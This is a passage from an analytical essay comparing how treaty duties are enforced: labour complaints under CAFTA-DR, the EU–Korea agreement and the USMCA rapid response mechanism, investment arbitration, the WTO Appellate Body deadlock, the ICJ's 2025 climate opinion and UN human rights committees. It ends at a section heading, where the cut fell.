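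Some of these problems came from how the United States built its case. International organisations had described widespread failures in Guatemalan labour enforcement, but the United States based its case on particular workplaces and used those reports only in rebuttal. A case about the whole system might have made a "course" easier to prove, although the United States would still have had to meet the trade condition.

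#### Was the panel right?

Critics of the ruling, including American unions, argue that it makes the duty almost impossible to enforce. They say employers dismiss organisers because they expect to gain from it, so requiring further proof of an advantage ignores the obvious motive. Employers, or workers who are afraid to speak, also usually hold the necessary evidence. On this view, a government can let exporters crush unions unless someone documents the commercial result in several separate cases.

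The best defence of the CAFTA-DR arbitral panel rests on the treaty's text. If every failure to enforce labour law at an exporting company affected trade, the trade condition would require only proof that the company exported. The panel noted that the labour side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement used the broader term "trade-related", so negotiators knew how to write a wider clause. The test was also possible to meet. The panel inferred an effect on trade at Avandia, and it named evidence that could have helped at other companies, such as a statement from a union organiser about how the dismissals had affected other workers. Two or three more cases as clear as Avandia might have produced a breach.

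The panel's reading of "affecting trade" seems reasonable, but the critics are right about its practical effect. A complainant had to document the harm at several workplaces, relying on frightened witnesses and with no power to compel evidence. CAFTA-DR caps the annual assessment for labour breaches at $15 million before adjustment for inflation, but even a much higher cap would not have helped the United States prove its case.

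### The European Union against South Korea

The EU–Korea trade agreement, in force since 2011, has weaker penalties but no comparable trade condition. The IELP Blog's *The Panel Report Under the EU-Korea Trade Agreement Concerning Labor Practices* (2021) quotes the text, in which the parties commit to "respecting, promoting and realising" the ILO's fundamental principles "in their laws and practices" and promise "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's fundamental conventions. Both duties are weak, since the first refers to broad principles and the second requires only effort.

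If 90 days of consultations fail, a party may take a labour complaint to a panel of experts, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. The panel can only recommend changes. A committee of the two parties then monitors what happens, and neither side may impose trade sanctions. The EU requested a panel in July 2019 and received its decision in January 2021, about eighteen months later.

#### Respecting ILO principles

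*And So It Begins* lists the provisions of Korea's trade union law that the EU challenged. The law's definition of workers excluded some self-employed, dismissed and unemployed people, and a union that admitted them could lose its legal status. The law also required unions to choose their officials from among their members and gave the government a role in certifying unions.

Korea objected that the chapter covered only trade-related labour matters. The Mexican business news site Opportimes reports that the experts disagreed and held both commitments to be legally binding whatever their effect on trade. The EU therefore did not have to identify a Korean exporter that had profited from the law. The experts found that the definition of workers, the exclusion of unions with members outside that definition, and the rule on union officials violated freedom of association. They rejected the complaint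 about certification.

The EU's case against Korea was also much easier to prove than the United States' case against Guatemala. The EU could prove most of its case by comparing the Korean statute with ILO principles, while the United States had to show that judges had failed to act for particular people. A procedure with weak fact-finding can work reasonably well when the alleged breach is in a published law.

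#### Making "continued and sustained efforts"

When the EU requested the panel, the agreement had been in force for more than seven years and Korea had not ratified four of the fundamental conventions. The experts held that Korea's promise to make efforts towards ratifying them was binding and had no fixed deadline. They required Korea to take more than minimal steps, but not to use every available means at all times.

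By that standard, Korea had done enough. *The EU-Korea FTA Labor Dispute*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the experts recognised Korea's "continued and sustained efforts" while recommending changes to its union law. Progress had been slow, but the government had taken steps towards ratification, including sending proposals to parliament. A state that did nothing for years would presumably breach the duty, but one that tried and repeatedly failed might never do so. The experts therefore read the phrase as requiring at least some effort towards ratification, but not ratification itself.

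#### What Korea changed

Korea ratified three of the four conventions in April 2021, according to the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and other groups in the EU. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *South Korea* (2021) lists these as the conventions on freedom of association, collective bargaining and forced labour. Korea did not ratify the fourth, a separate convention on abolishing forced labour, at that time. It also amended its union law.

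*The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* treats the ratifications and the amendments as results of the dispute. The ruling itself is a weaker explanation because of the timing. Korea's parliament passed the main amendments in December 2020, a month before the experts reported. It approved the three ratifications in February 2021, soon after the ruling, but the government had already proposed them. The complaint may have influenced both decisions while it was pending, as Guzman expects a procedure to affect negotiations before a ruling.

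Korean unions had also campaigned for ratification for many years, and the president elected in 2017 had promised it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre mentions both the unions' campaign and pressure from the EU. The complaint most plausibly strengthened Koreans who already wanted the change, perhaps by giving the government an answer to domestic opponents. There is no comparable country that faced no complaint, so nobody can say whether or when Korea would have acted without the complaint.

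The Korean case is still evidence that a procedure without sanctions can be useful. But Korea's government favoured much of what the EU wanted, so the outcome is weak evidence of how the same procedure would affect a government that gained from suppressing unions.

### The rapid response mechanism

When the United States, Mexico and Canada replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement with the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) in 2020, they changed the "affecting trade" test in a way that avoids the result in Guatemala. Under the USMCA's labour chapter, a failure to comply affects trade or investment if it involves a person or industry whose goods or services are traded or compete with those of another party. A panel must presume that the failure affects trade or investment unless the accused state proves otherwise.

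The new test would have changed most of the trade findings in the Guatemalan cases. The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel accepted that Avandia, Fribo and Alianza all exported clothing to the United States, which would have been enough to meet the test. Solesa would probably have qualified through its industry, because the United States imported millions of dollars' worth of Guatemalan rubber every year. In the port case, Guatemala would have had to disprove an effect on trade. The panel would then have had to decide whether the failures formed a course of action or inaction, a question it had avoided. The new wording alone could therefore have reversed the result, although the evidence about workers at Alianza and Solesa would still have been missing.

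#### How a case proceeds

The agreement also created a much faster procedure, the rapid response mechanism, for disputes about union rights in Mexico. It applies to individual workplaces in manufacturing, services and mining that produce traded or competing goods or services. The complainant has to prove only a denial of rights at one workplace, not a national pattern.

Any interested party may petition the US government, which has 30 days to review the petition, according to Wallace (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby. As under CAFTA-DR, a union does not need its own government's support, but it does need Washington to take up the case. The main steps after that are as follows:

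1. The United States asks Mexico to review the workplace. It may immediately suspend the final settlement of customs duties on the workplace's goods.
2. Mexico has 10 days to say whether it will conduct a review and 45 days from the request to finish it.
3. If Mexico finds a denial of rights, the two governments have 10 days to agree on a plan to correct it.
4. If they disagree, the United States may ask a panel to verify the facts, with a visit to the workplace if Mexico consents, and then to rule within a further 30 days.
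5. If the panel finds a denial, the United States may withdraw tariff preferences from the workplace's goods or impose other penalties. For repeated violations, it may refuse the goods entry.

The customs step is unusual because it puts pressure on the company before any ruling. Goods still enter the United States, but the importer does not know how much it will finally owe on them. The later penalties also fall on the workplace that violated workers' rights, whereas under CAFTA-DR Guatemala's government would have paid and the employers would have kept what they saved through the violations.

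#### Cases and outcomes

Counts of the cases differ slightly. Opportimes (2025) reports 31 invocations by the end of 2024, with gains for more than 43,000 workers and more than $6 million in back wages and benefits. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* counts 37 cases at 36 facilities by June 2025. HR Policy Global, an association of employers, counted 38 by August 2025, of which 30 were resolved and four were before panels. It also reported that two facilities had closed.

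Most of the 43,000 workers probably benefited from something other than back pay, such as a new collective agreement or a chance to vote for a union. Divided among all of them, the $6 million in back pay would come to about $140 each. The official figures combine new agreements and union votes with reinstatements, so they are a better measure of how many people the cases reached than of how much each person gained.

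At Akwel Juárez, Mexico agreed that the company would offer nine workers either reinstatement with full back pay or full severance, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *United States and Mexico Announce Course of Remediation at Akwel Juárez México*. At Transportista Kamu, a trucking company serving Hyundai, wrongly dismissed workers returned with back pay, and the company then signed an agreement that let union organisers meet workers, according to Rethink Trade (2026), which filed the petition jointly with the union. These remedies resemble the orders that Guatemalan courts had issued but failed to enforce.

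Cases have continued in 2026. In June, the US Department of Labor (2026) announced a request concerning the Newmont Peñasquito mine. In August, the United States closed a case at Grupo Yazaki, a car parts maker, after the company adopted guidelines on union neutrality and minority unions. Customs settlement on the company's goods then resumed, according to USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026).

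A petition would lead to a correction plan in about three months if each step took its full time, but some cases have taken longer. Wallace describes four plans announced in February 2026 for petitions filed between October 2024 and July 2025, so those workers had waited about six to fifteen months. That is still much shorter than the nine years in Guatemala.

Formal rulings have played a small part. Three unions filed a petition about the San Martín mine in May 2023, and *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* (Kagan, 2024) reports that the panel ruled for Mexico and against the United States in April 2024. The panel found that it lacked jurisdiction over the dispute, which went back to a strike begun in 2007. Most of what the mechanism had achieved by then came without a ruling, when companies changed their conduct after a complaint and a customs suspension.

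#### Has it changed Mexican labour relations?

The people who assess the mechanism often have a stake in it. The American Economic Liberties Project's trade programme files petitions itself, and government agencies report their own successes. Criticism from supporters is therefore informative. In the Project's announcement, Benjamin Davis, international affairs director of the United Steelworkers, acknowledges gains in some places but says the mechanism "has not actually changed the reality" for Mexican workers in general.

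In the Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026), Canadian and Mexican unions credit the mechanism with dozens of victories and call it a backstop to Mexico's own labour reforms. But they say that employer-friendly unions remain common, and that flawed investigations and slow panels have weakened enforcement. They also want Mexican labour authorities to have more money and real power to punish employers. A national inspectorate is still needed because a foreign government can pursue only a few dozen workplaces.

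There is good evidence that the mechanism changed conduct at particular workplaces, where companies reinstated workers or held votes soon after a case began. The evidence for Mexico as a whole is much weaker, because the country had begun a major reform of its unions and labour courts in 2019, and national improvements could come from the reform, the mechanism or both. Petitioners also tend to choose workplaces where they have strong evidence, and US officials can decline weak petitions, so a high rate of resolved cases does not show how the procedure would perform at an average Mexican factory.

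It is also impossible to tell which feature of the USMCA's rapid-response mechanism made it effective. Compared with CAFTA-DR, the mechanism drops the need to prove a pattern or a competitive advantage, allows workplace visits, sets short deadlines and puts the company's own exports at risk. The 1978 tanker rules raised the same difficulty. The Guatemala case shows that a complaint can fail because of the treaty's wording and the proof required, before any penalty is considered. The Korean case suggests that a penalty is not always necessary when the breach is visible and the government is willing to change. In Mexico, where the employer resists, the customs suspension is the most likely reason that so many cases settled before a ruling, but no case isolates its effect.

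#### A mechanism that runs mostly one way

The United States is both the main complainant and Mexico's largest export market. Under the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, Mexico can complain about an American workplace only if workers there are being denied rights owed under an enforced order of the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that protects union rights. This condition excludes most disputes, because a union would first have to win its case in the United States. Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) goes slightly further than the treaty text, describing the United States and Canada as not subject to the mechanism at all.

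Mexico's car industry, the main target of the mechanism, objects to the unequal treatment. Its association asked for a "truly trilateral" mechanism that would let Mexico file complaints against the other two countries, according to Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR*. The Canadian and Mexican unions share this objection and also want the mechanism to apply fully to the United States and Canada. But while the industry wants balance, the unions want more enforcement, including in agriculture.

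The United States has a commercial interest in enforcement. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress in December 2025 that enforcement was still insufficient and that this harmed American competitiveness. According to Opportimes, the Mexican consulting firm Ansley concluded that the mechanism had become an instrument of industrial policy. This commercial interest gives the United States a reason to pursue violations that a neutral government might ignore, which helps workers whose employers compete with American firms. It may also lead the United States to neglect other workers, and it gives Mexican companies grounds to see the complaints as protectionism.

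#### The 2026 joint review

The USMCA lasts sixteen years unless all three governments agree to extend it. Mondaq's *USMCA* explains that Article 34.7 required them to decide at a joint review in July 2026 whether to start a new sixteen-year term. If any government declines, all three must review the agreement every year until they agree to extend it or it ends.

Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said that she wanted to extend the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, according to The Straits Times' *US, Canada, Mexico review trade pact, likely putting it into limbo*. Donald Trump had repeatedly said that he did not. On 1 July, the United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form, which started the annual reviews, according to Legis1. The agreement remains in force and will expire in 2036 unless it is extended.

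The decision did not immediately change the rapid response mechanism. According to ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a negotiation tracker updated on 19 October 2026, the mechanism's legal rules are unchanged, but it has been on the formal negotiating agenda since late July. Comments for the joint review are due to the US Trade Representative on 12 January 2027.

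## Binding rulings on broadly worded duties

Arbitrators have ruled only once on the labour clause in CAFTA-DR, so the next government to complain will have a single decision to build on. A vague duty may become much clearer when tribunals hear hundreds of cases about it. Investment treaties and the World Trade Organization (WTO) are the best places to look for this effect. Their members have accepted compulsory jurisdiction, which means they agreed in advance to binding rulings on complaints from anyone entitled to bring them.

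### How arbitrators defined "fair and equitable treatment"

In an investment treaty, each government promises to protect the other country's investors, usually with "fair and equitable treatment" and compensation for expropriation. Most of these treaties also let an investor take the host state to arbitration without the support of the investor's own government, which removes the first obstacle that the Guatemalan unions faced. Few of the older treaties explain what "fair and equitable" means.

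In 2003, arbitrators gave the phrase a demanding meaning in a case against Mexico. Tecmed, a Spanish company, ran a hazardous waste landfill, and the Mexican environmental agency had refused to renew its permit. The arbitrators decided that the treaty protected the basic expectations the company had when it invested. Tecmed could expect the government to act "in a consistent manner, free from ambiguity and totally transparently", and Mexico had to pay it about $5.5 million. Hardly any government meets that standard in its ordinary dealings with companies. An award binds only the parties to the case, but later investors quoted the passage and many tribunals adopted versions of it.

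The Tecmed arbitrators also filled a gap in the rule on expropriation. Older treaties rarely specify when a regulation harms an investment so badly that it amounts to taking it. In *'Much Ado About Nothing'*, Radi credits the Tecmed tribunal with the first explicit use of a proportionality test in this field. Under that test, arbitrators ask whether the burden on the investor is reasonable in relation to the public aim.

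Tribunals differed in how they read the treaties. During its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina abandoned its promise to let gas companies calculate their charges in dollars. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought separate cases under the same treaty, and both tribunals found that Argentina had denied them fair and equitable treatment. But the CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's defence that the emergency had left it no choice, while the LG&E tribunal accepted it for nearly 17 months of the crisis. Arbitration had made the duty more demanding, but Argentina still could not have predicted what it would owe.

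### How often investors win, and how they collect

By the end of 2025, investors had brought 1,463 known cases under investment treaties, more than 400 of them since 2020, according to *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) by UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development. The true total is probably higher, because some cases stay secret for years. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) reports that the agency's annual counts for 2015 to 2022 later grew by about 20 per cent as hidden cases surfaced. It also reports that investors claimed $100 million or more in about 60 per cent of all cases, and more than $1 billion in 143 of them.

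Investors who bring claims often get nothing. The World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, had registered 1,085 cases by the end of 2025, including some based on contracts instead of treaties. According to a law firm's summary, HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026 key trends and insights* (2026), the parties settled or dropped 37 per cent of the cases that ended in the centre's 2026 fiscal year. Tribunals upheld at least part of the claim in 37 per cent of the rest, down from 57 per cent a year earlier. Investors therefore won a ruling in about 23 per cent of all the cases, although some probably also received money in settlements.

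Investors who win usually receive much less than they claim. HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics key trends and insights* (2025) compares awards with claims in 20 cases from 2025. Six investors received less than a tenth of their claim, eight received between a quarter and a half, and only five received more than three-quarters.

A state that loses cannot simply ignore the award. Under the convention that created ICSID, every member's courts must treat the money owed under an award like a final judgment of their own. For most other awards, the New York Convention of 1958 places a similar duty, with a few exceptions, on courts in more than 170 countries. Investors can therefore look for the state's property almost anywhere, but they target commercial assets because immunity laws usually protect embassies and military equipment. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, won $1.2 billion from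 Venezuela in 2016. American courts then let it pursue shares in the parent company of Citgo, a US oil refiner that belonged to Venezuela's state oil company.

Some states do not comply even with binding rulings. Spain cut its subsidies for renewable energy, lost more than twenty cases to investors, and has refused to pay most of the awards. In March 2025 the European Commission supported Spain by deciding that paying one award would be unlawful state aid.

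It is harder to tell how much the threat of arbitration changes what governments do. In 2013, New Zealand said it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes before introducing its own. Radi doubts that such effects are widespread. He cites research showing that investors mostly challenge executive decisions about guarantees they already hold, and that challenges to legislation usually fail.

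### How governments responded to the awards

Some governments tried to regain control over how tribunals interpreted the wording. In 2001, after investors had won early cases under the North American Free Trade Agreement, its three members issued a joint interpretation that limited fair and equitable treatment to the minimum that customary international law already required. The interpretation bound all later tribunals under that agreement.

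Canada and the European Union (EU) went further in CETA, the trade agreement they signed in 2016. It contains a closed list of the conduct that breaches fair and equitable treatment. The list includes denial of justice, a fundamental breach of due process, manifest arbitrariness, targeted discrimination on grounds such as race or religion, and abusive treatment such as coercion. Only the two parties can add to it. A tribunal may consider an investor's expectations if the government created them by a specific promise.

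Radi thinks the new text changes less than its supporters claim. CETA's annex on expropriation protects ordinary public-interest regulation unless its impact is so severe that it appears "manifestly excessive", which is close to the test most tribunals already used. He makes the same point about the clause on expectations, since the arbitrators who rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay in 2016 had also looked for specific promises. If he is right, governments excluded only the most ambitious readings and kept a moderate version of what arbitrators had invented, which they had not agreed to when they signed the older treaties.

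CETA also replaces arbitrators chosen by the parties to each case with a standing tribunal of 15 members and an appeal tribunal. Most of the agreement has applied since 2017, but these tribunals cannot open until every EU member state ratifies CETA. Radi expects them to disappoint many critics of arbitration, who object to any international body that can make a country pay for its environmental laws.

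Other governments moved to leave their treaties. In 2011, arbitrators ordered India to compensate White Industries, an Australian company, after Indian courts had taken more than nine years over the company's attempt to enforce an earlier award. India later sent notices to end its investment treaties with 58 countries. Its new model treaty omits fair and equitable treatment and requires investors to try the local courts first. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela withdrew from the ICSID convention between 2007 and 2012, though Ecuador returned in 2021.

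Many investment treaties continue to protect existing investments for ten or twenty years after a country leaves. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which covers energy investments, at the start of 2016. Rockhopper, a British oil company, sued Italy the following year and won about €190 million in 2022, but a review committee annulled the award in 2025.

### From a WTO complaint to retaliation

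WTO members' duties are mostly more precise than "fair and equitable treatment", but some use very general words. In the 1990s, the United States promised to open its market to foreign suppliers of "other recreational services (except sporting)". Antigua and Barbuda, whose online casinos served American customers, complained in 2003 that American gambling laws broke this promise. The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, ruled in 2005 that the words covered gambling.

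A WTO complaint begins with consultations between the two governments. If these fail, the complainant asks the members to set up a panel, and the accused government can block this request only once. In November 2026, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs of up to 37.5 per cent. Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains that Brazil can repeat the request at the meeting on 17 December, and the panel will then be set up automatically.

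The panel decides whether the measure breaks the rules. Either side used to be able to appeal to the Appellate Body. Murrill explains in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* that this body could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal interpretations. WTO members then adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, oppose it. Under the old GATT system, the loser alone could block adoption.

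The losing government then gets a reasonable time to comply. If the two sides disagree about whether it has, a compliance panel examines the new measure. The EU used this step against Colombia, which had imposed duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In October 2025 the compliance panel found that Colombia had not fully carried out the original ruling, according to WTO's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*. Colombia said it disagreed but would comply. It later told members that it had adopted a new resolution in November and expected to finish by March 2026, according to WTO's *Members consider request for panel to examine Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

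If the loser still does not comply, WTO members may authorise the winner to suspend trade benefits of equivalent value. The WTO reported that members authorised the EU to do this against the United States in a dispute over duties on Spanish olives. Bromund (2018), in *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement*, points out that the WTO arbitrates but imposes no penalties itself, so the complaining state has to do the enforcing.

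Enforcing rulings through retaliation favours large economies. A small country that raises tariffs on American goods mostly hurts its own consumers. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. It later obtained authorisation to suspend American intellectual property rights but did not use it, and the United States kept the gambling restrictions that Antigua had challenged.

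WTO remedies also normally exclude compensation for past harm. The loser only has to end the breach. In March 2002 the United States imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs in December. The threat of retaliation very likely contributed to that decision. But by then American steelmakers had received about 21 months of protection, and their foreign competitors received no compensation. A government that needs to protect an industry for only two years can break the rules, lose and comply without paying compensation. An investor who wins an arbitration, by contrast, receives money for past losses.

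### How often losing governments comply

Most studies of the WTO's early years found good compliance. In *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings*, Wilson (2007) counted 109 disputes with adopted rulings between 1995 and March 2007. The rulings found a violation in about 90 per cent of these disputes. Almost all the losing governments said they would comply, and most had already done so. Wilson directed the WTO's legal affairs division, so he had some stake in the result. In *The WTO Dispute Settlement System*, Davey (2005) calculated a successful implementation rate of 83 per cent for the first decade.

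These figures do not show how much compliance the binding procedure added. In *Enforcing International Trade Law*, Hudec (1993) studied GATT complaints from 1948 to 1989 and found that about 90 per cent of valid ones ended in full or partial satisfaction for the complainant, even though the losing government could veto a ruling. This similar rate suggests that high compliance is possible without binding rulings. Binding rulings may still have helped under the WTO, whose rules reached further than the GATT's and allowed governments to bring harder cases.

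### How one member stopped the appeals

Three members of the Appellate Body had to hear each appeal, and the WTO appoints members by consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States began blocking appointments consistently in 2017. METI's *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body* recounts how the members' terms ran out one after another, leaving only one by December 2019. The Appellate Body has heard no appeals since.

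One of the main American complaints was that the Appellate Body had created obligations that governments had not accepted. The central example is a calculation method called zeroing. Importing countries may impose extra duties on dumped goods, which are sold abroad for less than at home, but WTO rules require a "fair comparison" of the two prices. Suppose a foreign company charges $100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, one at $90 and one at $110. Its average export price is also $100, so on average it is not dumping. American officials who used zeroing counted the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, which produced a dumping margin of 5 per cent on sales of $200.

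The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States argued that no text forbade the practice and that the agreement told panels to accept any permissible interpretation by a national authority. Objections to the Appellate Body predated Donald Trump's presidency. In 2016 Barack Obama's administration refused a second term to a South Korean member, citing rulings that it thought went beyond his mandate.

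On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new WTO Appellate Body members for the 100th time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). It maintains that the WTO has not addressed its "fundamental concerns" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). The proposal to fill the vacancies has the support of 130 WTO members.

The blockage lets any losing government avoid a binding ruling by appealing. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and nobody can decide the appeal, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void".

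In February 2026, the United States appealed a panel ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had vetoed appointments. Renewable energy projects received a bonus if they used enough American steel and components. *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026), published by an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, explains that the United States did not deny breaking the rules and claimed only that the bonus protected "public morals", another broad phrase. The panel found no evidence of a moral purpose. Members of the government and Congress had defended the law on economic grounds, projects that used foreign steel still received the basic credit, and the bonus excluded steel from American allies as well as from China.

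Counts of such appeals differ. Jorge Castro, the director of the WTO's legal affairs division, counted 25 in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Naidu counts more than 30 and says developing countries filed more than half of them. Castro may have left out appeals that the parties later settled. In 2023, for example, the United States and India settled six disputes together, according to WTTL's *WTO advances EU's olives request, adopts panel ruling for Japan*, and some of these were under appeal.

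Some governments that criticise appeals into the void also file them. In EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), the EU complains that Indonesia appealed a raw materials ruling into the void after refusing EU offers of arbitration. In November 2025, the EU had made the same kind of appeal against a ruling in Indonesia's favour on EU stainless steel duties.

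#### The interim appeal arrangement

Some members have built a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. They send appeals to arbitrators and promise not to appeal into the void (Pahis, *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, 2024). By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had decided two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. One was the dispute over frozen fries. The United States and Indonesia do not take part, although the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has urged Indonesia to join (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026).

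Many governments outside the arrangement still settle their disputes or accept a panel's ruling. The WTO's March 2026 statement reports that, over two years, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and resolved eight other disputes themselves. IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* shows that panels still rely on the Appellate Body's interpretations, so its readings of broad clauses remain in use even though it no longer hears appeals.

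Governments seem to value the system less without guaranteed rulings. They brought 39 new disputes in 2018, but only 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The last two figures come from MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). The blockage is a plausible cause of the fall, though governments have also become more willing to impose tariffs without waiting for a ruling.

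### The security exception

WTO members disagree even more sharply about national security. Article XXI(b) of the GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States reads the whole clause as self-judging, meaning that the government invoking it makes the final decision on whether it applies.

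The first panel to rule on the exception rejected this view in 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods, and Russia invoked the security exception and claimed that nobody could review its use. The panel decided that a government may largely judge for itself what is necessary, but that a panel must check whether an emergency exists and whether the measures have a plausible connection to it. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine had plainly amounted to an emergency since 2014.

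In December 2022, WTO panels applied a similar approach to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and to an American rule on marking goods from Hong Kong. This time they ruled that there was no emergency of the required kind. The United States denied that the WTO had any authority to assess its security and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which was no longer functioning.

The United States has since tried to change the rule for everyone. Naidu describes three American papers between December 2024 and March 2026, which propose that a panel should only record that a government has invoked the exception. Three-quarters of the members could adopt this interpretation without a consensus. If they did, a government could protect almost any industry by calling it essential to security. The opposite reading also has a serious drawback, because trade specialists would have to judge whether a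 government faces a genuine threat. The 2019 panel dealt with this by leaving the choice of measures mostly to the government. This seems to fit the text better than the American reading, which makes the list of circumstances almost pointless.

### The climate opinion of 2025

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found a way to review obligations that states set for themselves, which had seemed harder to strengthen than vague ones. The UN General Assembly had asked the court what international law requires of states on climate change, after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu.

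The court unanimously rejected the view, held by many governments, that the content of their national contributions under the Paris Agreement was a matter for them alone. It pointed to the agreement's statement that each contribution "will" become more ambitious over time and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". From this and the agreement's aims, it concluded that a state must set its target with due diligence, meaning the serious effort one could expect of a government in its position. Together, the contributions must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A state must also take measures capable of achieving its announced target, though it need not succeed.

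The court allowed the standard to vary with each country's past emissions, wealth and circumstances. It also said that customary law requires all states to prevent significant harm to the climate, so a state that leaves the Paris Agreement still has duties. A state that breaches them may have to stop the conduct and, if a claimant can prove the causal link, pay for the damage.

The opinion is not binding, and no government has yet lost a case before the court under this standard. The 1.5°C test applies to the contributions of all countries together, and the court gave no formula for dividing the effort among them, so a government with a weak target can argue that others should do more. A later court could probably rule against a target so weak that no government making a serious effort would have set it, but it would have much more trouble ruling against one that is merely too low. Many major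 emitters have also not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so the new standard is most likely to have effect in national courts.

### When governments can disable a tribunal

Overreach by ambitious judges, which Helfer warns about, seems to explain only part of the Appellate Body's failure. The dispute over zeroing supports the view that it read too much into the rules, but the Inflation Reduction Act case does not, because the United States conceded that it had broken the rules and still kept the ruling from taking effect. More cautious judges might have delayed the blockage, but they would still have had to rule against the United States when it broke a clear rule.

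Bromund discusses another explanation, from the political scientists Skodvin and Hovi, who expect the United States to support international enforcement when enforcement will change other countries' conduct a lot and American conduct very little. The history of the WTO fits this quite well. American negotiators helped design the binding procedure, and American support fell as rulings against the United States accumulated. But we cannot tell from the theory whether governments objected to losing in general or to losing over duties they had never accepted.

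How much an unhappy government can damage a tribunal depends heavily on the rules for appointing judges. One WTO member could stop the whole Appellate Body by refusing to consent to appointments. No government can do this to investment arbitration, because an outside authority will usually appoint an arbitrator if the state refuses to choose one. A state that wants to escape arbitration has to leave its investment treaties one at a time and may face claims for years afterwards. Negotiators could protect a future tribunal in a similar way, with majority votes or automatic appointments. Some governments would then refuse to join, because they could not easily stop the tribunal if it gave vague clauses a meaning they disliked.

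## Complaints that end in non-binding findings

Governments that would refuse a binding tribunal sometimes accept a complaint procedure that ends only in an opinion. Under the four procedures compared here, people can complain without a government's help, which the Guatemalan unions could not do. The body that hears the complaint may publish a finding, recommend a remedy or offer to mediate, but it cannot compel the state or company to act. The results therefore give some idea of what complaints and publicity can achieve with almost no penalty.

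| | Duty | Who may complain | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN human rights committees | Human rights treaties: demanding, often in broad words | A person who claims that a state violated their rights | Find a violation and recommend remedies |
| National Contact Points | Voluntary standards for multinational companies | Affected people, unions and campaign groups | Mediate and publish a statement |
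| North American submissions | Effective enforcement of a country's own environmental laws | Any person or organisation in the three countries | Publish a record of the facts, without a verdict |
| Aarhus Compliance Committee | Public access to environmental information, decisions and courts | Any member of the public | Make findings, which the treaty's parties may endorse |

### Individual complaints to UN human rights committees

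Eight of the nine main UN human rights treaties allow individuals to complain to a committee of independent experts. A state has to accept this procedure separately from the treaty, and complainants must normally try the national courts first. If the committee finds a violation, it issues "views" in which it asks the state for a remedy such as compensation, a new trial or a change in the law.

The committee then asks the government what it has done and invites the complainant to respond. Some committees grade the results. The Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, uses a scale from A, for largely satisfactory action, to E, for measures that go against its recommendations. A grade describes a case on one date, so it may not reflect a remedy that comes years later.

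*A Room Full of 'Views'* (Ullmann and von Staden, 2023) matches every published decision from 1979 to 2019 with information on compliance. According to OpenGlobalRights' summary of the results, *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, states complied with between 19 and 39 per cent of the more than 1,400 decisions that found a violation. The figure depends partly on whether the researchers treated compliance as all or nothing or as a matter of degree, and the gap suggests that many governments do part of what a committee asks. The scores are based on what governments and complainants told the committees, and either side may exaggerate or stop replying.

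Researchers have found compliance rates of 50 to 60 per cent for judgments in the European human rights system and 14 per cent for those of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Both courts issue binding judgments, so binding force does not guarantee a better rate than the committees achieve. But the Inter-American Court often orders a state to prosecute offenders and reform its laws as well as pay the victim, so a government that pays but convicts nobody has not fully complied. The rates for the two courts and the committees therefore partly reflect how much each body asks of states.

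#### Why some remedies fail

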